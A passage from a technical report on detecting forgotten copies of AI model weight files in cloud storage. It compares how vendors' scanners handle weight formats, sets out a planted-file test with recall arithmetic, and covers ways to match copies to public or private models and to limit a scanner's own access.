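A weight file can also remain recognisable after encryption. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of safetensors that encrypts the tensors but leaves the header readable. This is partly because encrypting the whole file breaks existing software, which uses the header to load individual tensors without reading the rest. Encrypted tensors take up the same space as the originals, so the offsets remain valid and the file passes the safetensors test. The header shows the tensors' names and shapes, and has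 extra fields for the encryption, the access rules and a digital signature.

CryptoTensors, built by Zhu and colleagues, is only a proof of concept, and few forgotten files are likely to use it. The format would still suit a search well, because a scanner could find a file and report that its tensors are encrypted. The company could then deal with unprotected copies first. The scanner would have to check the header carefully, because users can encrypt some tensors and leave the rest readable.

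## What current products do when they meet a weight file

None of the DSPM vendors discussed here documents a test that identifies weight files from their first few kilobytes. Judging by their published lists of file types, most of these products would skip the example company's shards. Google's discovery service would recognise the shards by name but not open them. AI-SPM tools handle model formats much better, but most examine models that someone has registered, deployed or pointed out to them, which usually excludes a forgotten copy.

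### How a classifier arrives at a label

A document classifier first extracts the file's text, stripping the formatting from a Word file or PDF and using optical character recognition (OCR) on a scanned page. Then it searches the text. Netskope combines signals at this step, including keywords, dictionaries, regular expressions (patterns that describe a sequence of characters), checksums and proximity. A checksum lets the classifier reject most 16-digit numbers that aren't real card numbers, and proximity measures how close a number is to a word such as "passport". The classifier then assigns the file a data type, a sensitivity level and a confidence score.

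Netskope's DSPM can draw on 3,000 to 4,000 data types, up from an earlier limit of 50. The types Netskope describes include blood pressure readings, Indian voter IDs and access tokens for several cloud services, but not model weights.

Palo Alto Networks' Cortex has hundreds of built-in patterns and six main profiles, according to the company's *Cloud Data Classification*. Five of the profiles cover developer secrets, financial data, payment cards, health information and personal information. The sixth, "Sensitive", could cover weight files because its definition includes proprietary information, but its examples are things like internal IP addresses, licence plates and religious beliefs.

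Palo Alto Networks' *Topic classification* says that contracts and corporate strategies are easy to misclassify if they contain no known pattern. To address this, the company uses an AI model that assigns each document one of seven topics, such as tax documents or business continuity plans. The model reads only text documents and presentations, in seven file formats. An administrator can correct a wrong topic only by choosing another from the list or declaring that none applies, so someone who found a shard of a weight file couldn't use this feature to label it as a model.

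The header of a safetensors shard is text, but nothing in it resembles a customer record, and the rest of the file is numbers.

Some scanners try to read model weights as text. Google Cloud has a discovery service that profiles storage broadly and inspection jobs that customers set up for particular storage. When an inspection job doesn't recognise a file type, by default it converts the contents to UTF-8, a standard text encoding, and scans the result as plain text. Google warns that this affects the quality of detection.

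Even a chance match is unlikely. Suppose a pattern matches any nine digits in a row, like a US Social Security number without hyphens. The probability that nine random bytes are all digits is (10/256)⁹, or about 2 in 10 trillion. The 140 GB model has 140 billion places where such a run could start, so the chance of a match anywhere in it is about 3%.

In real BF16 weights the chance is lower still, because every second byte holds the sign and most of the exponent, and most of these bytes take one of a few values. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, as in the previous section's example, that byte is `;` or `<` in about 86% of the positive weights.

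### What the lists of supported formats leave out

Most products check the file type first and never read the numbers in a weight file. Amazon Macie accepts Avro and Parquet files, three kinds of archive, common office documents, emails and non-binary text. AWS calls everything else "unclassifiable", and Macie doesn't try to retrieve it. Macie would still count the 30 shards in the bucket's total of unclassifiable objects.

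Packing the files in archives can remove even that trace. Macie opens archives, up to a million files and ten levels of nesting, and inspects only the contents in a supported format. If the engineer had packed each shard in its own tar archive, Macie would open the archive, if it was within the size limit, and skip the shard. It wouldn't count the archives as unclassifiable, because tar is a supported format.

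Netskope's list of hundreds of formats includes WordStar, Lotus 1-2-3 and the message history of Yahoo Instant Messenger, but not safetensors, GGUF or PyTorch's `.pt`. It also includes Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML), a text format for statistical models such as regressions and decision trees, which Netskope puts in the category "Word Processor". The product can evidently extract text from a PMML file, but it seems to classify the file as a document rather than a model.

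Zscaler's list of file formats for its DSPM is much shorter and covers mostly documents, scripts and archives. It omits Safetensors, GGUF, `.pt` and `.bin` but includes `.dat`, one of the generic extensions that Sun and colleagues found on models in phone apps. A weight file with that extension might therefore pass the format check, but the classifier that then scans it looks for sensitive text.

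Proofpoint relies on Apache Tika, an open-source library that identifies file types and extracts their text. Proofpoint's *Supported File Types* warns that unsupported binary formats "may be ingested but not analyzed". It also says that the product searches JSON and YAML configuration files for passwords and other secrets. In the example company's bucket, the scanner would therefore probably analyse a configuration file of less than a kilobyte but not the 140 GB of weights beside it.

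Palo Alto Networks also uses Tika's file types in its product for scanning online applications, so the two vendors are likely to miss some of the same files.

According to Forcepoint's *Scanning Data Sources*, the company's DSPM scanner first records each file's name, type, path, length and permissions, and the dates it was created, last changed and last accessed. The scanner then tries to classify the file's contents. If the type isn't supported, the file is too large or the download fails, it marks the file "Filtered Out". It uses a separate status, "Not Classified", for errors.

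A shard would probably end up as "Filtered Out", but customers could still search the catalogue for its name and size. A large size and an old access date may be more useful for finding a forgotten model than anything a document classifier could extract from the contents.

Google's discovery service comes closest to recognising the files. It sorts what it finds into clusters of similar file types, including an "AI Models" cluster that Google marks "Not scanned at this time". The cluster covers 29 extensions, including `.safetensors`, `.gguf`, `.ckpt`, `.pt`, `.pth` and those of the obsolete GGML, GGMF and GGJT formats.

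Under the four stages, a file in this cluster can count as examined and recognised, because the service identifies it as a model by its name. Whether it also counts as reported depends on what the customer sees and does. "AI Models" is a file type, so a reviewer can't tell from the cluster whether a bucket holds a public model anyone can download or the company's main product.

| Product | Documented treatment of a `.safetensors` shard | What it records about the shard |
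|---|---|---|
| Amazon Macie | Skips it as unclassifiable | Includes it in the bucket's totals |
| Google Cloud discovery | Doesn't open it | "AI Models" cluster |
| Google Cloud inspection job | Reads it as plain text | Any matches with sensitive data patterns |
| Netskope DSPM | Not on the format list | Not stated |
| Zscaler DSPM | Not on the format list | Not stated |
| Proofpoint DSPM | May ingest it without analysing it | Not stated |
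| Forcepoint DSPM | Probably filters it out | Name, type, path, size, dates and permissions |
| Cortex Data Security | Has no built-in profile for weights | Not stated |

A product might still find a file whose format is missing from its list. These lists mostly describe which files the scanner can extract text from, and a vendor might handle models in a separate part of the product without updating the list. Zscaler's DSPM list omits `.bin`, for example, but its AI-SPM demonstration analyses a `.bin` file. Customers may also be able to add rules. Netskope uses file names as one of its signals and allows custom regular expressions, so a rule for names ending in `.safetensors` might be possible even though the format isn't on its list.

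Documented behaviour can also change without any action by the customer. Google says it may move files between clusters and start scanning types it previously skipped. Opening model files wouldn't necessarily help it find weights, because scanning a safetensors file for card numbers would take longer than the current check of the file's name and reveal less.

### When the extension decides

Google's scanner relies on file extensions and media types, which are short labels such as "text/plain" that software attaches to files. Google gives the example of a `.txt` file that contains a table in CSV format. The scanner treats the file as plain text because of its extension, so it can't use information about which column each value belongs to.

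Google puts `.bin`, a common extension for PyTorch models, in its "Executables" cluster alongside `.exe` and `.dll`. A bucket with 30 `.bin` weight shards would therefore look like a store of old software. A reviewer looking for private models would have little reason to open it, and might well approve moving it to a cheaper storage tier that other scanners don't cover.

Files without a familiar extension go into a cluster called "Unknown". These would include shards from a Hugging Face download cache, whose names are hashes, and PyTorch's distributed checkpoint files, because `.distcp` isn't in any of the clusters. Orbax sometimes names a chunk `0.0`, which would presumably also go into "Unknown", since Google mentions `.1` and `.2` as typical unknown extensions. The discovery service doesn't open anything in "Executables" or "Unknown", so it can't correct a misclassification by reading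 a file's first few bytes.

The "AI Models" cluster can also include files that aren't models. It covers `.npy`, which can hold any NumPy array, `.tfrecords`, which usually holds training data, and `.nc`, the usual extension for NetCDF, a format popular with climate scientists. A company that does a lot of scientific computing could have trouble finding its real models among these other files.

Vendors don't agree on what an extension means. Google treats `.pb` files as AI models because TensorFlow, its framework for training models, saves them with that extension. Netskope lists `.pb` as source code in PureBasic, a programming language. Netskope may check a file's bytes before classifying it, but if it goes by the extension alone, its scanner would treat a TensorFlow model as PureBasic code.

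JFrog sells software for storing and distributing code packages. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that its Xray scanner identifies model types by the binary header and the file extension. Whether Xray recognizes a renamed file depends on whether it requires both to match or accepts either one. If it requires both, it would miss a GGUF file renamed to `.bin`, even though the file still starts with the letters "GGUF". Xray's list of nine types includes PyTorch and GGUF but not safetensors.

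### Where AI-SPM tools get their list of models

An AI-SPM tool that recognizes every model format can still miss a weight file if it doesn't scan the location where the file is stored. Vendors build their inventories in different ways, most of which are better at finding models in use than forgotten copies.

Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a scanner for models that engineers have recorded in a registry in Azure Machine Learning, the company's service for training and running models. The scanner supports more than a dozen formats, including safetensors, GGUF and `.pt`, and runs once a week, with a limit of 10 GB per file. Developers can also start a scan from the automated pipelines that test and release their software.

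This preview scanner doesn't scan unregistered models, and someone who copies 30 shards to a storage account for another team has no reason to register the copy. It also doesn't support workspaces or registries that use a private link, a connection that avoids the public internet. A company with a valuable model is especially likely to use one, so the scanner could miss the official copy of the model as well as the forgotten ones.

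Orca Security, a cloud security company, finds AI projects through managed services such as Amazon Bedrock and through more than 50 common software packages, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. On a working machine, an installed copy of PyTorch is a good clue that a model is nearby. In the example company, though, PyTorch would have been on the system disk of the machine the team shut down. The detached volume contains only data, and a bucket has no installed software.

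Palo Alto Networks has a feature for finding forgotten models that are still deployed. According to the company's *Don't Let Inactive AI Models Linger* (2025), Cortex reads cloud logs to see how often each model has run and flags any with no activity for 30 days. The company's example is a chatbot test that a developer never shut down. This would be useful for finding a model that is still connected to sensitive systems. But nobody can query a weight file on a detached disk, so the file would leave no record of use in the logs and Cortex would have nothing to flag as inactive.

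According to *Unmanaged AI Models*, the older Prisma Cloud product identifies model files on virtual machines in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. *Unmanaged AI Models* doesn't mention buckets. It lists one supported repository, Hugging Face, and 13 model families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT. A company's private fine-tuned version of Llama might still match if the files kept their original names or structure. A model with its own architecture and name would probably be worth more to a thief, but it might not match anything.

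Cortex's newer documentation is broader but less specific. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) defines a self-managed model as one that a company runs on its own infrastructure, including one it built itself. That definition would cover the example company's model while it was running. Cortex continuously scans for "AI model deployments", which suggests that it looks for models set up to run rather than files in storage. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Cloud AI Security use cases*, the product discovers self-managed models, but the document gives no file formats and doesn't explain the method.

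A third product, Prisma AIRS from Palo Alto Networks, has the most complete list of formats. *Supported Model Formats* includes safetensors files, the index files that accompany sharded models, GGUF, several versions of PyTorch, and Flax, a library for JAX. Developers can call the scanner from their own programs, and *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages* says that it can read models in Amazon, Microsoft and Google storage without a manual download. The scanner therefore supports the relevant formats in one of the places where forgotten weight files may be stored, but the developer still has to tell it which model to scan.

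Palo Alto Networks sells most of what a search for forgotten weights would need, but in separate products. Its data classifier covers buckets and disks, and Prisma AIRS can parse weight file formats. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a direct connection between the AI inventory and the data classifier. That would be the natural place to combine file parsing with storage coverage, but the connection is meant to show whether models train on or process sensitive data. The documentation does not indicate that the data classifier can use Prisma AIRS to recognise a weight file.

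### What Zscaler and BigID claim

Zscaler is one of two vendors that claim to search storage for models. Its *Hidden Cost of Open Source AI* says that the company's AI-SPM scans cloud machines and storage for models and inspects pickle, PyTorch, Keras and ONNX files. It also mentions models from Hugging Face and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

The post doesn't explain how the product recognises a model file. The best clue is a demonstration in which Zscaler's tool identifies DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a public model for writing code, and analyses its weight file, `pytorch_model.bin`. The original file is 2.69 GB, which suggests that the tool can handle a `.bin` file more than twice the size that Netskope's DSPM accepted in late 2025. But the file has a standard name and sits in a standard Hugging Face folder, so the tool could have recognised the name, the folder or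 the bytes. Only recognising the bytes would reliably work on a renamed shard.

Zscaler's other descriptions don't confirm its claim to search storage. Its launch announcement promises to scan "all of your AI models, agents and services" but gives no formats or method. The current product page focuses on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and settings that change unnoticed. Its example of something forgotten is a test endpoint, an address through which software can send requests to a model, rather than a weight file. A buyer should test the storage search, preferably with a safetensors file, since Zscaler doesn't name that format.

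BigID, a data security company, makes the claim that best fits the example. It says it scans S3 buckets, file stores and databases for files and binaries associated with AI models, such as those from PyTorch and TensorFlow. BigID's *Autodiscovery for AI Assets and Models* extends the claim to any unstructured data source the customer connects, in the cloud or on premises, and says the product can alert users to large language models saved there. This would include models that were never deployed.

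BigID attributes the detection to its "unique classification capabilities" but doesn't list file formats or size limits, or say whether the product reads file contents. Neither page mentions detached volumes or snapshots. If BigID relies on file extensions, it could find the shards in the bucket but miss hash-named ones in a download cache.

| Tool | How it finds models | Would it find the shards in the bucket? |
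|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI model security | Registrations in Azure Machine Learning | No |
| Orca | Managed AI services and installed software | Unlikely |
| Cortex inactive models filter | Cloud logs | Unlikely |
| Prisma Cloud | Model files on virtual machines | Buckets not mentioned |
| Prisma AIRS | The developer chooses a model | Only if someone chooses this one |
| Zscaler AI-SPM | Scans machines and storage by an undisclosed method | Possibly |
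| BigID | Scans files in connected data sources by an undisclosed method | Probably, if the claim holds for safetensors |

### Tools that look for malicious models

Many model scanners are designed to keep dangerous models out of a company, not to find the company's own models in the wrong place. Zscaler demonstrated the kind of attack these scanners are meant to stop by hiding code in a copy of the DeepSeek model. When a user loaded the model, the code stole the machine's AWS credentials in under 10 seconds and sent them to another server. The model then worked normally, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. Zscaler's scanner looks for the instructions in a pickle file that make such code run.

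This goal affects which formats a vendor supports first. Pickle files are the obvious priority because they can carry hidden code. A malware scanner has little to look for in a safetensors file because it holds only data, which may be why neither Zscaler nor JFrog lists the format. But Casey and colleagues found safetensors more often than any other format. A company that chose safetensors because it was safer to load may have made its lost weights harder for a scan to find.

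A scanner that reads the right format can still give an unhelpful result. Microsoft's scanner checks for malware, unsafe operators (model operations that could do harm) and exposed secrets such as passwords. A forgotten copy of the example company's model would probably pass all three checks. The scanner would have worked as intended, but its clean result could reassure a reviewer who should be asking why the copy exists. In the four-stage formula, the chance of recognition could be close to 1 and the chance of a useful report close to 0.

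Tools for finding shadow AI (AI that employees use without approval) have a similar limitation. BigID looks for model files, and also searches company email for sign-up messages from AI services and source code for calls to those services. The purpose is to find models in use that the company hasn't vetted. If the tool flagged the example company's shards, the reviewer might recognise the company's own approved model and close the alert, even though this copy shouldn't be there.

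Palo Alto Networks lists preventing model theft among the benefits of removing inactive models, especially those with public endpoints, and Zscaler names theft as one of the risks that AI-SPM should address. To address it, a tool would need to know which models belong to the company and where their copies are supposed to be. Cortex fetches details such as the author, licence and number of downloads from Hugging Face, but these are of little use here because a private model has no such page. A large model file with no public match could be the most valuable file in the account, but a tool that ranks risk by public reputation would probably not put it at the top.

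### The 140 GB model under Google's and Microsoft's rules

Google and Microsoft document their rules in enough detail to predict what would happen to the example model. Suppose a bucket contains three copies. The first is the original 30 safetensors shards of about 4.7 GB each, the second is a single 140 GB safetensors file, and the third is the 30 shards with their extension changed to `.bin`. For the Microsoft case, suppose the company has also registered the same three versions in Azure Machine Learning.

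| Copy | Google Cloud discovery | Microsoft, if registered | Microsoft, if not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 `.safetensors` shards | "AI Models", not opened | Scans each shard weekly | Doesn't scan |
| One 140 GB `.safetensors` file | "AI Models", not opened | Too large to scan | Doesn't scan |
| 30 `.bin` shards | "Executables", not opened | Extension not listed | Doesn't scan |

Google's discovery service would treat the shards and the single file alike, because it classifies them by extension without opening them, so a size limit doesn't matter. Assuming it lists every file in the bucket, it would recognise 31 of the 61 weight files, or about 51%. It would put two of the three complete copies in the right cluster and classify the third as software, although the third's bytes are identical to the first's.

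A Google inspection job would treat the three copies alike and give a worse answer than the discovery service. It supports none of their file types, so by default it would convert them all to text and search them for sensitive data. With no limit on the bytes per file, it would read 420 GB and almost certainly find nothing. The discovery service labels two of the copies correctly without reading any of that data.

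Microsoft's result depends first on whether the model is registered. If a registered copy is split into 30 shards, every file is in a supported format and under the 10 GB limit. The single file is 14 times the limit. The result for the renamed shards is harder to predict, because Microsoft lists safetensors with its usual extension but doesn't say whether the scanner also checks the header. A registered model presumably stays in the inventory even when Microsoft can't scan its files, since the entry comes from the registration.

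None of this helps with copies outside the registry. If the engineer registered the 30 shards and then copied them to an ordinary storage account for another team, Microsoft's model scanner would check only the registered set each week.

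## Testing a search for weight files and repairing its gaps

Documentation describes what a scanner should do with a weight file, but finding out what it does in a particular company requires giving it files to find. No published test appears to measure how many weight files any DSPM or AI-SPM product finds, and vendors' accuracy figures are a poor substitute. IBM commissioned the testing company Tolly to measure one of IBM's data classifiers on databases, flat files, images and an email system. Tolly's *Sensitive Data Discovery and Classification at Scale* reports 98.6% accuracy on structured data and 100% on unstructured data, but a product could score 100% on documents and still skip every shard of a model's weights. Forrester's *What To Know When Evaluating Sensitive Data Discovery And Classification Solutions* warns buyers not to rely on accuracy claims alone.

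The closest published experiment, in Canale and Soulis's *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), tested software that looks for unapproved AI agents, rather than weight files, on Windows computers. They set up 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, and repeated the test five times. The harmless workloads included "behavioural twins", which were the same programs as the agents but connected to services that don't use AI. Two simple behaviour-based rules flagged every twin. Their own detector flagged none of them and caught every agent in most of the runs, although it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. A test of a search for weight files should likewise include look-alikes and more than one scan.

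### Planting 60 harmless models

A company can make test files by filling a model's structure with random numbers. The files have valid headers and realistic sizes but are worthless to a thief. The numbers should follow a bell curve so that their exponents look much like those of real weights, which makes the files a fair test of a statistical classifier.

Sixty files are enough to cover the main cases:

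| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Storage | Bucket, attached volume, detached volume, old snapshot |
| Format | Safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch ZIP file, piece of a PyTorch distributed checkpoint, raw numbers without a header |
| Name | Usual name, hash without an extension, generic name such as `backup.dat` |
| Size | 40 MB, 4.7 GB, 12 GB |

The four kinds of storage, five formats and three names make 60 combinations. The company can rotate the three file sizes so that each appears 20 times and every format appears in every size. The sizes test vendors' documented limits. A 40 MB file is over Fortinet's default limit but under its maximum, 4.7 GB is over the limit Netskope had in late 2025, and 12 GB is over the 10 GB that Microsoft allows for scanning a registered model. The whole set is about 335 GB, which would cost around $33 a month even if all of it were on volumes at $0.10 per gigabyte.

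The planted files should be in separate places, ideally in several accounts and regions, because thirty shards in one folder test the scanner's access only once. Each volume or snapshot should hold one planted file, along with ordinary files to make it realistic. The company should also plant look-alikes, such as a table of embeddings, a weather archive, an encrypted backup and a video file with the extension `.bin`, to count the scanner's false alarms.

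Planted files are easier to find than forgotten ones, if only because they are newer. Zscaler, for example, scans newer data before historic data even in a full scan. An engineer can backdate files on a disk, but S3 sets its own date when someone uploads an object, so a fair test of old objects means leaving them in place for months. The people who run the scanner shouldn't know about the test, or they may adjust the settings. Someone should keep a list of all 60 planted files and delete them afterwards, including the snapshots, so that they aren't forgotten too.

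### Counting the misses by stage

For each planted file the scanner misses, the company should work out which of the four stages failed. The product's inventory shows whether the scanner reached the storage. Access logs, if the company has turned them on, show whether the scanner read the file. The catalogue shows what label the product gave the file. Finally, the company should check whether an alert reached a person.

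The figures below are invented. They assume that 90% of the files get through each stage, with the counts rounded.

| Stage | Files that get through | Files lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 54 | 6 |
| Examined | 49 | 5 |
| Recognised | 44 | 5 |
| Reported | 39 | 5 |

If each of the four stages succeeds 90% of the time, overall recall is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Making any one stage perfect would raise recall only to 73%. To reach 95% recall, each stage would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

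Another scanner might also find 39 files but miss all 15 in snapshots and six elsewhere. Its recall would be the same, but its gaps would be much easier to fix. If the company gave it access to snapshots and it handled those files correctly, recall would rise to 90%. The count by stage and storage type is therefore more useful than the overall score.

Even a scanner that finds all 60 planted files may miss others. If m is its true miss rate, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − m)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives m ≈ 0.049, so the company can be 95% confident that the scanner misses fewer than about 5% of such files. One miss would raise that bound to 7.7%. For snapshots alone, finding all 15 rules out only miss rates above 18%, and lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 planted files without a miss.

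These bounds assume independent results and apply only to cases like those the company planted. Finding all 60 is no evidence that the scanner can read a striped disk or an account that nobody connected. The test also gives equal weight to each kind of storage, but most of a company's real forgotten copies may be in snapshots. If so, the snapshot result is a better guide than the average.

### Starting from a list of every file

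Many DSPM products scan only files they can extract text from, which excludes most weight files. A search for weights can instead list every file, use metadata to select possible weight files, and read only the start of each.

A list of the objects in a bucket is easy to get. AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory* describes a daily or weekly list of objects and their metadata, which AWS produces without slowing other requests. AWS's *S3 Metadata live inventory tables schema* describes a table that customers can query. Each row gives one object's name, size, date, storage class and encryption key. AWS charges for adding existing objects to the table, plus a monthly fee if the bucket has more than a billion objects.

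Disks take more work to search because AWS can list the volumes and snapshots in an account but not the files inside them. The search would have to mount a temporary copy of the example company's old snapshot or read its blocks directly, but neither method requires reading all 140 GB of weights.

The search would then select any file that meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is larger than 100 MB.
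- Its extension is one that model formats use.
- Its name contains a shard number, such as `00007-of-00030`.
- It is in a folder with a checkpoint index, such as `.metadata`.

The rules overlap on purpose. *Towards Compliant Data Management Systems for Healthcare ML* (2020) points out that an extension search misses compressed files and files given the wrong extension, for example by a bug in the code that saved them. The size rule catches most large models in either case. All four rules could still miss a small model with a misleading name.

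The next step is to read the first 64 KiB of every selected file. For a million selected files, that is about 66 GB, less than half the size of the example model. In the earlier example of 30 shards among a million small files, the search would read only about 2 MB.

Reading 64 KiB is enough for most of the format and exponent tests described earlier. A safetensors header can be longer, so if it appears cut off, the program should request the rest instead of rejecting the file.

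A company wouldn't have to write all of this itself. AIROM, an open-source program that makes inventories of AI models, datasets and related software, identifies local weights from their first bytes. It lists eight formats, including safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch's ZIP format and ONNX, but not PyTorch's distributed checkpoints. The company could run a tool like this on mounted disks and add tests for the formats the tool doesn't cover.

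The invented figures for the example company in the first section gave an expected recall of 14%. If the search examined and recognised every file it reached, with the other probabilities unchanged, recall would rise to about 47%. If the chance of reaching the detached volume and the snapshot also rose to 0.95, the same as for the bucket, recall would be about 86%. The remaining 14% would be missed because the search still couldn't reach the storage or nobody saw the alert.

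### Using Macie to choose which buckets to check

Macie's totals of unclassifiable data can help a company with thousands of buckets pick out the most suspicious ones to search first. The totals, which AWS reports as *unclassifiableObjectSizeInBytes*, include objects that are in an unsupported storage class or lack the extension of a supported format. They would therefore include shards with hashes for names, which many other tools overlook.

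Macie also breaks down the unclassifiable total by cause. In AWS's sample record, three objects totaling 2,999,826 bytes are unclassifiable because of their file type. They average about 1 MB each, so that bucket is unlikely to hold a large model. The example company's bucket would show 30 objects totaling 140 GB, or about 4.7 GB each, and should go near the top of the list. Macie would count old checkpoints in Glacier Deep Archive under storage class instead.

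The average object size can be misleading in a mixed bucket. If the 30 shards were among a million images of 100 KB each, the unclassifiable objects would average only about 240 KB. It is safer to check every bucket with a large total size and use the average only to decide the order.

A low total doesn't mean a bucket has no forgotten weights, since it leaves out weights packed in archives. Macie's console covers only general purpose buckets and shows one region at a time. AWS explains that a restrictive bucket policy can also stop Macie from retrieving the metadata in its daily update. The company should therefore treat a bucket with missing figures as unsearched.

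Macie's totals don't show which file types are involved. In AWS re:Post's *Can Macie be leveraged to find S3 file type distribution?*, a customer with several thousand buckets asked for that breakdown. One reply suggested running a discovery job, but the customer said it would be costly and wouldn't cover the files Macie can't classify. An S3 inventory can supply the breakdown by extension, so a team can use Macie to identify a bucket and the inventory to list its files.

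### Telling private models from public downloads

A search that recognises weights well will find many public models. Suppose a company's storage holds 300 copies of public models and three forgotten copies of its own, with every copy split into 30 shards. A perfect detector would raise 9,090 alerts, one per shard, and only 90 of them, about 1%, would be for the company's own weights. A reviewer who opened a few dozen at random would probably see only public models and might well turn the alerts off.

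Comparing each file's cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with the hashes of public models can identify public copies. If this removed 90% of the public shards from the alerts, 900 would remain alongside the 90 private ones. Grouping shards by folder would reduce those 990 alerts to 33, three of which would be the forgotten copies. One person could review them all in a day or two.

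Matching file hashes should work well for files that people download and don't change. *ZipLLM* (2025) found that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded an unmodified model again. The company therefore doesn't need to know which repository a file came from. But the hash no longer matches if even one byte changes, as *TensorDex* (2026) notes. Calculating a hash also requires reading the entire file, so it makes sense only after the search has narrowed down the candidates.

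Hashing parts of a file separately can match files that differ only in places. Content-defined chunking divides a file at points determined by its contents, so an insertion near the start doesn't change every later chunk. Hashing each tensor can match a model even after someone has divided it into different shards. It can also identify layers that didn't change during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). How much will match depends on the models. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) examined 900 models and found that duplicates made up only 5.72% of the storage for their layers.

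Tensor names and shapes take much less work to compare because they are in the file's header. However, fine-tuning usually changes the numbers but not the names or shapes, so these can't distinguish a private fine-tuned version of Llama from the public original. A company that dismissed every file with Llama's tensor names would discard some of the alerts it most needs. Before closing an alert as a public download, the company should match the whole file or every tensor's values to the original, because one matching chunk doesn't rule out fine-tuning in other layers.

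Researchers have also developed tests for whether two models share an origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the similarity of two sets of weights with the similarity expected from independent training. The method detected the connection between Llama 2 and Llemma even after Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), equal to 37.5% of the tokens originally used to train Llama 2.

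In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) calculate a similar score without running the models. On their benchmarks, which included GPT-2, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models. In a small Llama 2 case study, it also correctly classified three related and seven unrelated pairs or checkpoints.

Shared origin doesn't show whether a model is private, since a private version of Llama and a public one both descend from Llama. These tests are more useful for comparing an unknown file with the company's own models. If the file descends from one of them, someone should investigate it even if no hash matches. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family to estimate which of two checkpoints came first. This could help a reviewer work out where a stray copy fits in the company's training history.

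| Comparison | After renaming | After fine-tuning | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Hashes of chunks or tensors | Works | Works only on unchanged parts | Mostly fails |
| Tensor names and shapes | Works | Usually works | May fail if the format changes |
| Test for shared origin | Works | Worked in published tests | Worked in Thakur and Khoury's tests |

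Tests of whether two models share an origin require the models to have compatible structures and must read far more than a file header, so they are better suited to the last few dozen unresolved cases than to an initial scan of a million files.

### Keeping a register of approved copies

The company needs a register of where each of its models is supposed to be, because even a perfect match with one of them doesn't show that the copy is in the wrong place. An entry could list the model's tensor names and shapes, the size and hash of every shard, the approved locations, and an owner and deletion date for each copy. The search can then report any copy of a private model outside those locations.

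The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, asks signatories to keep such a register for unreleased models, listing every device and location that stores the model's parameters. It also asks them to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. These protections apply until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so retiring a model doesn't end the protections for its old snapshots. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The example company may not be one of them, but it could use the same kind of register.

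RAND comes closer to requiring a search. At the second of its five security levels, which should stop most opportunistic professional attackers, a company must either prevent copies that break its storage rules or regularly search its network for them. At the third level, meant to withstand insiders and organised criminals, the company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places and employees can't simply make another copy. The engineer in the example could then give the other team access to the model without uploading 30 shards to a bucket.

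Preventing new copies is better than finding them later, but it doesn't deal with copies that people made before the rules changed. A register also misses forgotten copies, but it becomes much more useful when compared with the results of a search. Unregistered copies that the search finds may be forgotten weights, and registered copies that it misses reveal gaps in its coverage. If the search finds eight of ten registered copies, its recall on those is 80%. Recall on forgotten copies is probably lower, since they tend to be in less accessible places.

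### The risk of a scanner that can read everything

A scanner with access to every bucket, disk and encryption key is an obvious target. An attacker who took it over could find and copy the company's most valuable model. RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people emergency access to sensitive data and sometimes to all the relevant keys, because these accounts bypass many other defences. A scanner with similar permissions would raise much the same concern.

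Broad access also conflicts with the stricter rules for protecting weights. At RAND's third level, even authorised users can't read the weights directly. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should authorise only the software and people that need access, and check those permissions at least every six months. Software should also decrypt parameters only into non-persistent memory, so a scanner would violate the code if it saved a decrypted copy to disk.

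Security scans can leave copies of a disk behind. AWS's *Set up snapshot retention and EC2 scan coverage* explains that GuardDuty normally deletes the snapshots it takes to scan a machine's volumes for malware. It keeps them if it finds malware and the customer has turned on snapshot retention. A snapshot lock, which prevents deletion, also stops GuardDuty from removing a snapshot after a clean scan. If the disk held the example company's 30 shards, the snapshot would be another complete copy of the model. The company should search for leftover scanner snapshots as well as its own, and set an expiry date for any it needs to keep.

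Vendors commonly address the access problem by running the scanner in the customer's account. Zscaler installs the software that manages its DSPM scans there, and Palo Alto Networks requires this setup, which it calls "outpost" mode, for some databases. Running the scanner there avoids sending whole disks to the vendor and lets the customer control the scanner's network connections. Some danger remains, because the scanner can still read the data and may run code that the vendor updates. The customer should block outgoing connections except for a low-bandwidth channel that carries results. Findings take up only a few kilobytes, so the channel can be slow enough that sending 140 GB of weights would take a long time and should set off an alarm.

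A metadata-first search can further reduce the scanner's access. The main scanner needs permission only to list files. A small program in the company's account can read the beginnings of selected files and return the format, tensor names and test results, but no weights. The program shouldn't let the scanner request bytes from arbitrary positions. RAND points out that code which reads one weight at a time can be run repeatedly to extract them all, and the same applies to a program that returns 64 KiB at a time.

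The search also doesn't need the key to the official copies, because the company already knows where they are. The S3 metadata table shows which key protects each object. If the company uses a dedicated key for its weights, any large object that uses it outside the approved buckets is suspicious, even if the scanner can't open the object. A person with the right access can then check it. This method won't find copies saved under a different key, so the header program still needs to read ordinary storage.

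For most companies, these precautions make the risk worth taking. Many already let a security product copy disks and read buckets, and having it recognise weight files adds little to what an attacker could do with that access. A company whose model would attract a capable attacker has more reason to separate the permissions for listing, reading and decrypting files, and to grant the decryption permission only during a search.
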